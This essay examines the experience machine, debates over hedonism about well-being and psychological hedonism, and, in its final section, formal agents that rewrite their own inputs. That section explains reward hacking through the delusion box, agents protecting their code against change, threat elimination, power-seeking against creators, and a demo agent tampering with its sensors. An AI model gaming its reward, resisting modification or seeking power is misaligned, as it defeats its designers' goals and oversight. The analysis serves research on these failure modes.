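The obvious objection is that Bramble has changed the machine. Nozick says that his 1989 version provides the felt pleasures of "loving someone and being loved in return". Bramble considers a similar objection and concedes that if a machine could really do this, plugging in would be best. He then argues that we shouldn't trust our intuition against plugging in, because we can't clearly imagine how the machine would work out the right behaviour. But we can imagine an experience without imagining how a machine would produce it. Few of us can imagine how electrodes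 would produce the smell of coffee, but we can imagine smelling it. We can also imagine feeling entirely loved by someone who turns out not to exist.

To make the task easier, Bramble describes a Same-Experiences Machine, which calculates everything that would have happened if you had stayed outside and gives you exactly the experiences you would have had. He thinks entering makes no difference to your well-being, though he accepts that some readers will disagree. Most of Rowland's respondents probably would, since they preferred reality even when it was no happier. But to calculate the world's future in complete detail, the machine might have to simulate your friends so thoroughly that they were conscious. You would then have real company inside, so the machine would no longer test the value of a life without company.

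### The experience requirement

A hedonist can instead accept that the machine offers the best life and defend this claim, usually by appealing to the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm you without affecting your experience. On this view, if your colleagues mock you behind your back and it never changes how anything feels to you, the mockery hasn't harmed you.

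Bramble defends the requirement that anything that benefits us must affect our experience. If fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could benefit them after their deaths. Bramble argues that it can't, because Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously successful after they died, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. He admits that posthumous success might have done them a little good, too little to make their lives fortunate, but he can't think of a principled reason why such benefits would always be small.

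This argument works best against theories that value fame or satisfied desires, because people can become famous or have their desires satisfied after they die. It is weaker against theories that value knowledge or friendship, which are also the goods that people expect to lose in the machine. Bramble asks why we should have to be alive to receive a benefit that doesn't involve our experience. For knowledge, at least, the answer seems simple, because the dead can't know anything. They can't be anyone's companion either, so both goods end at death even if their value doesn't depend on how it feels to have them.

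Philosophers also disagree about what the experience requirement is. Hawkins distinguishes the claim that a good life must contain good experiences from the claim that anything that affects your well-being must enter your experience. The first is much easier to accept. Aristotle observed that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through their whole life. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* imagines that you are about to become a zombie, which behaves as you do but has no experiences. A devil threatens to replace the zombie with an indistinguishable one. You would probably not spend your last conscious day trying to prevent it. But people who think a life without experience is worthless can still think a deceived life is worse than an undeceived one.

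Even the second claim may not lead to hedonism. Hawkins describes a view on which facts about the world can be good for you, but only if you know about them. For example, a novelist's success benefits her once she hears of it. This view meets the experience requirement as Hawkins states it, but someone in the machine wouldn't get the benefit, because a person can't know about a success that never happened.

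Bramble would say that the view breaks the requirement. He considers someone who has both pleasure and fame, and then loses the fame without finding out. If the fame was part of what benefited her, she is now worse off although her experience hasn't changed. His version of the requirement rules this out, so it protects hedonism from the machine. But it does so by denying that two lives that feel the same can differ in value, and Nozick's supporters believe they can. They will probably give up the requirement rather than their intuition.

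### Richer experiences than pleasure

The experience requirement doesn't imply that pleasure is the only valuable kind of experience. Bramble assumes this further claim. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) rejects it but agrees that everything good for a person is part of their experience. Someone looking at a great painting may feel pleasure, but they also notice its colours, puzzle over its meaning and feel moved by its story. Kraut thinks all of this makes the experience good. If someone gave you the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound, you would feel cheated.

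Kraut then asks what the machine takes away. A three-year-old who chose to taste chocolate cake for the rest of her life would have a poor life because her experience would be so narrow, and it would be just as poor if the cake were real. A music lover who hears Bach's sonatas for solo violin in the tank is wrong about where the sound comes from, but the music is just as beautiful. He also compares the machine to fiction. Readers of *Madame Bovary* spend hours absorbed in a woman who never existed and whose life they can't affect, and this does them no harm.

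The violin example should trouble anyone who thinks that machine experiences are worthless. The fiction example is less convincing, because readers know that Emma Bovary is invented. A reader who believed that she was his wife, and who turned down dinner with friends to be with her, would be much more like someone in the machine. Kraut leaves aside the problem of false friends, which is the most difficult one for his view.

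Kraut suggests that even if some goods do lie outside experience, any amount of them may be worth less than a sufficient amount of good experience, so ignoring them would make little practical difference. Similarly, he holds that no number of years would make the life of an imaginary oyster with very faint pleasures better than a good human life. He thinks that we can know this from our own experience and that it needs no further explanation. But his opponents could say, just as confidently, that no amount of simulated affection is worth as much as being loved.

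Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues that we should take seriously the view that a being matters morally because of its functional properties, roughly what its mind can do. Consciousness might be enough for moral value but not necessary, and it might add fairly little. Hedonists can accept this view because it concerns which beings matter morally, not what makes a life go well. But they would then have to explain why consciousness matters so much more for well-being than for moral standing.

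### Finding a role for reality

Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau argue in *Well-Being: Reality's Role* (2016) that reality has no workable role in a theory of well-being. Such a role is at least harder to find than Nozick's supporters tend to assume. If contact with reality is a separate good that improves any life containing it, then a prisoner in constant pain gets some benefit from seeing his cell as it is and loses that benefit if he starts to hallucinate a garden, which few people would want to tell him.

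If pleasure is instead good for you only when it comes from contact with reality, the prisoner's clear view of his cell is worth nothing, which seems more plausible. But a lifetime of joy in the machine is also worth nothing, so it is no better for you than a coma. Most people who refuse the machine probably don't believe that either, and it would mean that Kraut's music lover gets no benefit from Bach.

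The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes a middle position, holding that well-being is authentic happiness. As Hawkins explains his theory, you have to be happy to be well off, but you are less well off than you think if your happiness depends on false information or on values that aren't really yours. You can never be better off than you think. Reality therefore matters to well-being on this theory, but it still has no value to the man in the cell. The theory doesn't specify how much a given illusion reduces well-being, which anyone deciding whether to enter the machine would need to know.

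### Truth-adjusted hedonism

Hedonists can give reality a role in well-being by adopting Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism. As Bramble describes it, a pleasure adds more to your well-being if you take it in something true. Suppose two fathers are equally delighted that their daughters have won a prize, but only one of the daughters has won. Her father's delight adds more to his well-being than the other father's does to his. Most pleasures in the machine are about things that aren't happening, so they count for less.

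This defence depends on how much less false pleasures count. Suppose a pleasure in something false has a quarter of its normal value. A real life with 100 units of pleasure is then worth 100, and a machine life that feels the same is worth 25, which agrees with most people's judgement that the real life is better. But Nozick's machine can offer far more pleasure than ordinary life. If it supplies 1,000 units, life in it is worth 250, and you should plug in. To prevent this, false pleasures would have to count for less than a tenth of their normal value. A better machine would require an even lower figure, so only a value of zero would rule out every machine.

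The adjustment also depends on what a person is pleased about. Someone in the tank who enjoys how a violin sounds, and doesn't care who is playing it, is pleased about something true, because it really does sound that way to him. His pleasure should therefore keep its full value. That seems the right result for Kraut's listener, but it also means that people could avoid the penalty by caring only about their own sensations, which is not the lesson Nozick wanted us to draw.

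A hedonist theory that gives less weight to pleasures based on false beliefs also needs a rule for pains based on false beliefs. A woman who wrongly believes that her son has drowned grieves as deeply as if he had. If false pains count for less, her grief is less bad for her than it feels. If they don't, the theory must explain why truth matters for joy but not for grief.

Whether truth-adjusted hedonism is still hedonism depends on what we take to be essential to hedonism. Feldman keeps the claim that nothing is good for you unless you take pleasure in it, so he disagrees with Nozick and holds that a joyless life in full contact with reality is worth nothing. But Feldman gives up the claim that two people who feel the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off, which is how Bramble defines hedonism. Truth-adjusted hedonism is also not a mental state theory, because a friend's secret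 contempt can lower the value of your pleasure without changing anything in your mind.

Fanciullo (2020) proposes a related amendment, objective hedonism, on which the worth of what you enjoy affects how much the enjoyment adds to your well-being. Enjoying a friendship might then count for more than enjoying a soap opera. An objective-list theorist could agree with all of this except the claim that friendship is worth nothing to someone who doesn't enjoy it. Both amendments still treat pleasure as central to well-being, but neither defends the claim that Nozick attacked.

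### Hedonism after fifty years of the machine

These defences are not all compatible. A hedonist who relies on the experience requirement can't also adopt truth-adjusted hedonism, because it lets facts that never affect your experience change how well off you are. And someone who explains the intuition away as a moral confusion or a product of evolution doesn't need to show, as Bramble tries to, that it is correct. The explanations for the intuition are easier to combine, but hedonists who rely on them would still have to show that pleasure is the only good.

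Recent verdicts vary considerably. Buscicchi concludes in his thesis that experience machine thought experiments, including the newer comparisons of whole lives, don't prove hedonism false, and that pleasure and pain are still plausible candidates for what makes a life good or bad. He also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, in which he declares the first generation of these thought experiments dead. Weijers was one of his thesis supervisors, so the most favourable assessments of hedonism come from a fairly small group of connected people.

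Many writers still reject hedonism. The philosopher Kieran Setiya writes in his newsletter that living well depends on more than your mental states, and that hedonism is false. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an article about what could be good or bad for AI systems, presents the experience machine as an argument for preferring desire or objective-list theories, but claims only that "many of us" would judge life inside it to be considerably worse.

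Philosophers still debate hedonism, however. *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* includes a 2026 chapter on it by Bradley. In a conference talk that July, Moore (2026) assessed current arguments for hedonism from the experience requirement and from the resonance requirement, the idea that whatever is good for you must appeal to you in some way. Bramble accepts the first requirement but rejects the second. He imagines a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to find himself enjoying *Please Please Me*. Bramble thinks the pleasure is good for the man anyway.

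## What refusing the machine shows about human motives

Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, so it is false if even one person knowingly turns down the more pleasant life for the sake of something else. Hedonism about well-being could be true even if people want many things besides pleasure.

In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) calls a desire instrumental if someone has it only because they believe satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. Any other desire is ultimate. Psychological hedonists agree that people want money, friends and warm meals, but think people want these things only for the pleasure they expect from them.

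### The argument from refusal

The argument against psychological hedonism is short:

1. If psychological hedonism is true, nobody turns down the option that they believe will give them the most pleasure.
2. Some people believe that the machine would give them the most pleasure.
3. Some of those people would turn it down.
4. So psychological hedonism is false.

Line 2 excludes people who refuse the machine because they expect a power cut or think the bliss would wear off, since a hedonist would refuse it for those reasons too. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* gives a clearer case. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than doing the science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, agreed that this was possible and resolved never to take them.

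Unlike the argument about well-being, the argument about motives doesn't depend on most people refusing, or on inferring what is good for people from what they prefer. It is also supported by some refusals that aren't evidence about well-being. If a student stays out of the machine because of responsibilities to others, the refusal doesn't show what makes the student's own life go well, but the student does seem to want something besides pleasure.

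*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) suggests that people may refuse because life in the tank is unattractive or leaves the productive and social sides of human nature undeveloped. This helps Silverstein defend hedonism about well-being, because an ugly or stunted life can still be good for the person living it. But someone who gives up a lifetime of bliss because life in the tank is ugly is not a psychological hedonist. Many of the explanations for refusing that support hedonism about well-being are also evidence against psychological hedonism.

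### The displeasure of deciding

A hedonist can reply that the prospect of entering the tank is unpleasant, so people who refuse are still avoiding displeasure. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examine this reply in *Unto Others* (1998), a book about the evolution of unselfish behaviour. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a course handout on their argument, distinguishes two versions of the reply.

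In one hedonist explanation of the refusal, people dread the interval between agreeing to plug in and losing consciousness of the outside world. Sober and Wilson reject this for the reason Nozick gave, that the bliss would outweigh the dread. In the other explanation, the displeasure comes earlier, while people are deciding. They find it much more painful to think about life in the machine than about ordinary life, and they choose the option that is more pleasant to think about. Sober and Wilson accept that this makes hedonism a theory about pleasure and pain in the present moment, but they still conclude that the experience machine doesn't refute it.

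An example with invented numbers shows how this reply weakens hedonism. Suppose the rest of your ordinary life would bring you 100 units of pleasure, the machine would bring 1,000, and thinking about the machine takes away 5. Anyone who wants the most pleasure should plug in, since 995 is more than 100. To predict a refusal, the hedonist has to ignore both the 1,000 and the 100 and count only how the thought of each option feels now. The theory can then explain the refusal, but it no longer implies that people pursue the most pleasure they can get, which is what made it interesting.

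People sometimes behave as the reply describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of people who avoid the dentist, or who would love to see another continent but won't face the flight. Immediate distress probably explains some refusals of the machine too. But psychological hedonism has to explain all of them, and plenty of people go to the dentist despite the distress.

A present-moment hedonist can say that those people find the thought of rotten teeth even worse than the thought of the drill. That may be so, but if thoughts about the distant future can affect how people feel now, the hedonist has to explain why the thought of lifelong bliss doesn't cheer them up. For someone who wanted only pleasure, it should be the happiest thought they had ever had. Silverstein has good reason to welcome a hedonist reply, but he finds this one unconvincing. He thinks the thought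 of plugging in would distress people precisely because they want more than artificial experiences.

The aversion might instead be a brute reaction, like a fear of spiders, with no desire behind it. Sober and Wilson point out that plugging in resembles suicide, which may be enough to repel people. One could check this by offering a tablet that removes the dread. People who are afraid of spiders are usually glad to lose the fear, but a man who stays out of the machine to bring up his children would not want a tablet that made him willing to leave them. A determined hedonist will say that he finds the thought of taking the tablet unpleasant too. But without an independent measure of which thought is more pleasant, the hedonist can say this about any choice.

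### A mother and her son's postcards

We want a hot bath because it feels good, but some things please us only because we already wanted them. A woman who is delighted that her candidate has won an election would have felt nothing at the news if she hadn't cared who won. In sermons published in 1726, Joseph Butler argued that pleasure typically comes from getting something we already wanted. Sober and Wilson reply that this doesn't rule out a desire for pleasure as the source of the earlier desire. Perhaps the woman wanted her candidate to win only because she expected to enjoy it.

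*Altruism and hedonism* objects that the hedonist account gets ordinary wanting wrong. If someone shows you a cake, you want the cake. You don't first want a pleasant experience and then work out that you need a cake to get it. The hedonist could say that you want the cake because you've enjoyed cake before, but that wouldn't explain why you wanted your first one.

People usually feel pleased when they get what they want, so we can seldom tell from everyday life which of the two they were after. A false belief can give them one without the other. The handout imagines a parent whose only child moves to Australia for good. The child may live and send postcards, or may die while someone else keeps the postcards coming. The parent's experience is the same either way, so the parent can prefer the real postcards without giving up any pleasure, and the freebie problem arises again.

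Suppose a mother will suffer if she acts on her preference. Her son is ill in Australia. If she chooses the treatment, he will recover, but she will receive false news of his death and grieve for years. If she chooses the postcards, he will die and she will go on believing he is well. Either way, she will forget making the choice.

A parent who wants only her own pleasure should choose the postcards, but surely most parents would choose the treatment. Fear of machinery can't explain that choice, and neither can reluctance to leave a familiar life, since they would keep the same house and neighbours either way.

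The reply about present displeasure doesn't explain this case well. Both options are dreadful to think about, but she pictures herself in mourning if she chooses the treatment and contented if she chooses the postcards. The only painful thing about the second picture is her son's death, which she would never feel. If that picture is still worse to imagine, the obvious reason is that she wants him to live. Her distress comes from that desire, so it can't show that the desire was really for relief. If relief were all she wanted, a tablet that made her stop caring about him would do just as well.

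Her choice also counts against psychological egoism, the broader view that people's ultimate desires are all about themselves. Refusing Nozick's machine doesn't necessarily count against it, because someone who refuses so they can write a real novel wants more than pleasure but may still be thinking only of their own life.

Sober and Wilson prefer an evolutionary argument to the experience machine, and it also centers on parents. Garson explains that natural selection could have made parents look after their children in two ways. It could have given them an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or given them an ultimate desire for pleasure and made them enjoy childcare. Sober and Wilson think that both designs were probably available to our ancestors and took about the same amount of energy to run. But parents of the second kind would stop looking after their children if they stopped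 expecting to enjoy it. The first design is more reliable, so it is more likely to have evolved.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that the belief might be so deeply rooted that no evidence could shift it. Garson replies that a mutation could still stop the belief from developing, and that even slight differences in reliability can matter over enough time. He calls the argument strong but not decisive, which is fair because evolution doesn't always produce the most reliable design. Like the example of the mother, the argument suggests that parents care about more than how they feel, since a parent who wanted only pleasure would have reason to pick the postcards.

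Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, reverses Sober and Wilson's verdicts on two arguments against psychological hedonism. He finds their evolutionary argument too weak as it stands and defends the experience machine as a good argument. He seems right about the machine, at least if hedonists can answer it only by dropping the claim that people seek the most pleasure available.

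### What formed a desire and what the desire is for

Silverstein accepts that people who refuse the machine care about more than their experiences, and he uses pleasure to explain how they came to care about other things. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that a desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when it brings unhappiness. For example, a student might take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and in time want to do it for its own sake. She would then carry on for a while even if she stopped enjoying it.

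He adds what Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it. Experience therefore weakens the single-minded pursuit of happiness and strengthens desires for friendship and independence. It also strengthens the desire for contact with reality, because people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering. Losing touch with reality in the machine would be painless, but people's desires developed in a world without such exceptions.

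This is a believable account of how people might come to want reality, but it doesn't rescue psychological hedonism. Suppose two brothers learned as boys never to eat wild mushrooms. When an expert tells them that a plateful is safe, one brother eats it, because he was only avoiding poison. The other believes the expert just as firmly and still refuses. Fear of poison explains how he acquired his aversion, but he is no longer refusing in order to avoid poison. Similarly, people who are sure that the machine would be blissful and still refuse it are not refusing for the sake of pleasure, even if pleasure explains how they came to want reality.

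Silverstein says explicitly that people want things other than happiness for their own sake, and he is concerned with what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy misreads him when it objects that his argument depends on psychological hedonism, which the machine seems to refute.

Silverstein's argument about well-being has a different weakness. He claims that all our desires can be traced to happiness, and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. But natural selection also shaped our desires, according to their effects on reproduction, and few people conclude that having descendants is the only thing good for us. Silverstein also admits in a footnote that happiness may not be the only source of desires. He says his arguments don't depend on this, which is true when he is only casting doubt on our intuitions about the machine, but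 his stronger conclusion about well-being seems to require that happiness be the only source.

Garson distinguishes inferential hedonism, the traditional view that people's ultimate desires are all for pleasure, from reinforcement hedonism. Reinforcement hedonism is the view that people can have ultimate desires for anything, including the welfare of others, but that these desires last only because they are associated with pleasure. The pleasure may come from merely imagining that the desire is satisfied, which is how a monk can keep wanting sex all his life. Garson rejects inferential hedonism and defends reinforcement hedonism, which is compatible with refusing the machine.

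Garson takes some support from an experiment on rats by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. A rat drank sugar water and was made ill several hours later. It went after the sugar water as eagerly as before the next time it had the chance, and lost interest only when it tasted the drink and at once felt sick. Garson takes this to mean that the rat wanted the drink, and that the nausea changed how much it wanted it. He concedes that the result also fits inferential hedonism, since the rat may have been after the pleasure it expected. Some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, without greatly enjoying it. But Garson knows of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something without expecting any pleasure from it.

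If reinforcement hedonism is true, a desire should fade once its link with pleasure is broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same test to psychological egoism, using the example of a soldier who wants to save others. He may have acquired that desire only because helping people used to benefit him, but what he wants now is to save them. Egoists would have to show that such desires soon disappear when they no longer benefit the person who has them, and the encyclopedia reports that evidence of this "has not been forthcoming". Refusing the machine can't provide that evidence, because people would make the choice only once.

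### What a questionnaire can show about motives

Most people who read Nozick's own scenario say they would refuse the machine. But ticking "yes" on a questionnaire brings no bliss, so a psychological hedonist has reason to tick whichever answer feels better. If refusing makes people feel brave or decent, a large majority could refuse even if all of them were hedonists. These answers show what people believe, or like to believe, about themselves.

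Respondents may also be wrong about their motives. Hewitt's point that we can't see where our judgements come from applies here too, and a hedonist may suspect that an unconscious desire for pleasure motivates every refusal. But that suspicion needs evidence. Sober and Wilson complain that philosophers often accept hedonism until someone disproves it, and Garson agrees that neither side deserves that advantage.

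Choices with real stakes would help show people's motives. The AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists announce experiments in advance, describes one in which participants choose for a person called Alex. He will receive two economics books with either handwritten notes from their authors or indistinguishable fakes, and he prefers the real notes. Participants decide how much of a surprise cash bonus he should lose to get them, both when he will learn which he has received and when he won't. The researchers planned to compare these decisions with answers to a hypothetical question about the experience machine.

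This design makes authenticity require a sacrifice, which avoids the freebie problem. But Alex makes the sacrifice, so the experiment is better suited to showing what people think is good for someone else than what they want for themselves. If participants made it, they would remember acting generously or honestly, and a hedonist could say that they acted for the satisfaction of that memory. Nozick's machine and the mother's choice rule out the memory by stipulation, which no ordinary experiment can do. Imaginary cases can therefore separate motives that real choices leave mixed together, although they are poor evidence of what people would do.

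Status quo bias may help defenders of hedonism about well-being, but it is another problem for psychological hedonists. Someone who passes up a more pleasant life because it is unfamiliar isn't maximising pleasure. It doesn't help to say that losses hurt more than gains please, because people inside the machine wouldn't know they had lost anything. The hurt would have to come before they entered, so the hedonist would again be relying on present displeasure.

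A better reply is that the bias distorts people's forecasts. Psychological hedonists say only that people pursue what they expect to be most pleasant, and the familiar option may seem more pleasant than it is. A survey could check this by asking respondents, before they choose, to rate how enjoyable each life would be. If those who refuse give the machine the lower rating, their refusals don't count against psychological hedonism. But about two thirds of respondents chose reality in Weijers's tidied-up version, which describes the machine as far more enjoyable. Unless most of them disbelieved this, a mistaken forecast doesn't explain their choice.

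## The delusion box: formal agents that control their own inputs

Philosophers have to infer what people want from their choices, and a determined psychological hedonist can always suggest a hidden motive. A mathematical agent avoids this dispute because its designer specifies what it maximises, and anyone can work out which actions follow. In 2011, Ring and Orseau analysed four such agents that can rewrite their own observations, and argued that three of them would do so, including two that receive no reward.

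### An agent that considers every possible world

All four agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compare it to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by working through every possible combination of moves. AIXI similarly considers every possible action in every way the universe might be.

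At each step, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, h. The agent begins with a prior probability for every computer program that might be producing its observations, and it discards any program that would have produced different ones. A utility function, u, gives each history a number, and a horizon function, w, sets how much each future step counts.

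To choose an action, the agent works out which observations might follow and how probable each one is, according to the programs it hasn't discarded. It adds up the weighted utility along each possible future, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. If ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a, the value of that action is:

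v(ha) = the sum, over every possible o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action:

v(h) = w × u(h) + the highest v(ha)

This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, done with impossible thoroughness. The four agents differ only in u and w.

### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation, oᵉ. The box applies a function, d, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each action has two parts: an ordinary action that affects the inner environment and a program that defines d. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

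Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and reads a thermometer. It can turn on the heater, or it can program the delusion box to report 20 degrees while the tomatoes freeze. The box represents any means of controlling what reaches an agent's sensors, such as taping a photograph over a camera lens.

The word "delusion" is slightly misleading. Nozick's customers forget that they chose the machine, but this agent has worked out that the box probably exists and has written the program itself. It can have accurate beliefs about the frozen tomatoes. Its utility function determines whether those beliefs affect what it does.

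| Agent | Utility function | In words | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | u(h) = rₜ | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ) | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step counts half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | u(h) = 1 if oₜ matches the prediction, otherwise 0 | A point for each correct prediction of an observation | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
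| Knowledge-seeking | u(h) = −ρ(h) | Minus the prior probability of all the programs that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

(Ring and Orseau define utility as a number between 0 and 1, which −ρ(h) isn't. Adding 1 would fix this without changing any of the agent's choices.)

### How sure the reward agent has to be

The reward agent's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. The only consideration against doing so is that the box may not exist. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

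Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of ignoring it. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 at each step. If there is no box, assume that it gets nothing. Trying is therefore worth at least P per step. If the agent ignores the box and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, assume that the world happens to pay the maximum of 1. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box once

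P > P × r + (1 − P)

Moving the terms in P to one side gives P × (2 − r) > 1, so the condition is

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.1 from ordinary life will use the box once it is about 53% sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to about 67% at an average of 0.5 and about 91% at 0.9. The agent with the worst prospects has the lowest threshold, which resembles Nozick's concession that someone in constant pain might reasonably choose the machine. But an agent that is doing well refuses the box only because it doubts that the box exists. Once it is certain, it will use the box even if it expects an average reward of 0.99 from ordinary life.

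These figures are upper limits, since Ring and Orseau show only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. With r at 0.5 and P at 0.6, trying the box is worth at least 0.6 and ignoring it at most 0.7, so these bounds don't show which is better. The agent may well start much earlier. If it still earns its usual r after sending a program to a box that doesn't exist, trying the box is worth P + (1 − P) × r, which is more than r however small P is.

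### A goal defined on observations

An agent that pursues a goal instead of rewards can also have a use for the delusion box. For example, the agent's goal might be to bake a loaf of bread, with a utility function that counts the goal as achieved when the camera shows a baked loaf.

Each step counts half as much as the one before, so achieving the goal after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Let s be the smallest number of observations that would meet the goal, and n the number of actions the agent needs to meet it without the box. Faking the observations is worth at least P × 2⁻ˢ, since the attempt fails if there is no box. Baking the bread is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ. The agent will therefore use the box once

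P > 2ˢ⁻ⁿ

If baking takes ten actions and faking a picture takes one, the threshold is 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512. If faking saves only one step, the threshold is 1 in 2. If faking saves no time, the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box. Speed is the box's only advantage in this derivation, but an agent that might burn the bread would have a further reason to prefer the faked picture.

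A baked loaf and a picture of one have the same value under g, because g depends only on what the agent has observed. The history also records the agent's actions, including every program it has sent to the box, but g ignores them. This makes the utility function equivalent to a mental state theory of well-being.

An agent's vulnerability to the delusion box therefore depends on whether its utility function is input-based, meaning computed only from what the agent observes. Whether the designer calls the quantity a reward or a goal makes little difference. Hibbard (2012) draws this lesson in *Model-based Utility Functions* and proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead.

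### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The easiest observations to predict are the ones it writes itself, so this reward may not lead it to study the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar worry about agents that only minimise surprise, which would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. It adds that theories of this kind usually avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal and making it value information.

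Ring and Orseau also explain why the agent finds the box before it has learned much else. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ. Suppose all the worlds containing a box have a combined prior probability of 1 in 1,024, while the exact world the agent inhabits has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent makes about 10 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but would make about 100 before it learned exactly how its world works. It therefore has good reason to stop after 10 and program the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

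The knowledge agent instead tries to make ρ(h) as small as possible, which means ruling out as many possible worlds as it can. With the same numbers, watching the box's output can never bring ρ(h) below 1 in 1,024, because every world with a box would show the agent the same thing. Observing the inner environment can bring ρ(h) down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce.

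The knowledge agent's utility also comes from its history, without direct access to the state of the world, but the inputs it writes for itself score badly. So a utility function that depends on the agent's inputs doesn't always lead to the box. It does when the agent can write inputs that score well.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, but this seems too quick. An agent can avoid deceiving itself without doing anything its designers want. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to heat the greenhouse once it had learned all it could about frozen tomatoes. Hibbard makes the related point that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers will want agents that do many different things.

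### Rats, drugs and survival

Researchers often call an agent's seizure of its own reward signal wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry and neglected to eat. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's lever for the reward agent. No analogy can be as exact for agents without a reward signal, but he thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea to them.

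Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a human drug user, except that the agent changes only its reward, so it can still reason and still receives its other inputs from the world. Its box is therefore like Hindriks and Douven's experience pill, which did not alter perception. The goal and prediction agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer perceive the world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people, and it is certainly closer to Nozick's tank.

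So far nothing can harm the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which the reward agent's code can change only into a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box report 0.

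The best reward agent keeps its reward at 1 while its code is intact, so a reward below 1 means the code has changed. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is still running, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so their best behaviour is identical. The argument covers only agents that already know how their environment works, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same in the long run from agents that have to learn.

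A rat that stops eating will eventually die at the lever, but the reward agent would take great care of itself, because each further step with its code intact earns it another reward of 1. An agent occupied with its own reward is not necessarily harmless. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite an argument that AIXI would seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they chose.

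The agents that blind themselves face a harder problem, since they can't watch for danger while the box is hiding the world. The goal agent might first find somewhere safe to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Even looking for danger makes the prediction agent do worse, because unfamiliar observations lead to prediction errors. The knowledge agent protects its code too, but survival isn't enough for it because it has to keep learning.

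### The blue tile

A program called AIXIjs runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a demonstration in which an agent searches a small maze for a dispenser that gives reward. In the standard maze, the dispenser gives 100 three times out of four and each move subtracts 1, so the agent can average at most about 75 per step. The demonstration's maze also contains a blue tile. An agent that steps on it modifies its own sensors so that every later observation shows a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely.

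The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it looks for the dispenser, as its designer intended. Once it is within six steps of the blue tile, it stops searching and heads straight for the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action now gives the same enormous reward.

Aslanides writes that this is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do, so the demonstration illustrates the theory more than it tests it. But it does show that an agent's earlier behaviour may reveal little about what it will do later. Until the tile came within range, this agent behaved just like one that would never have touched it.

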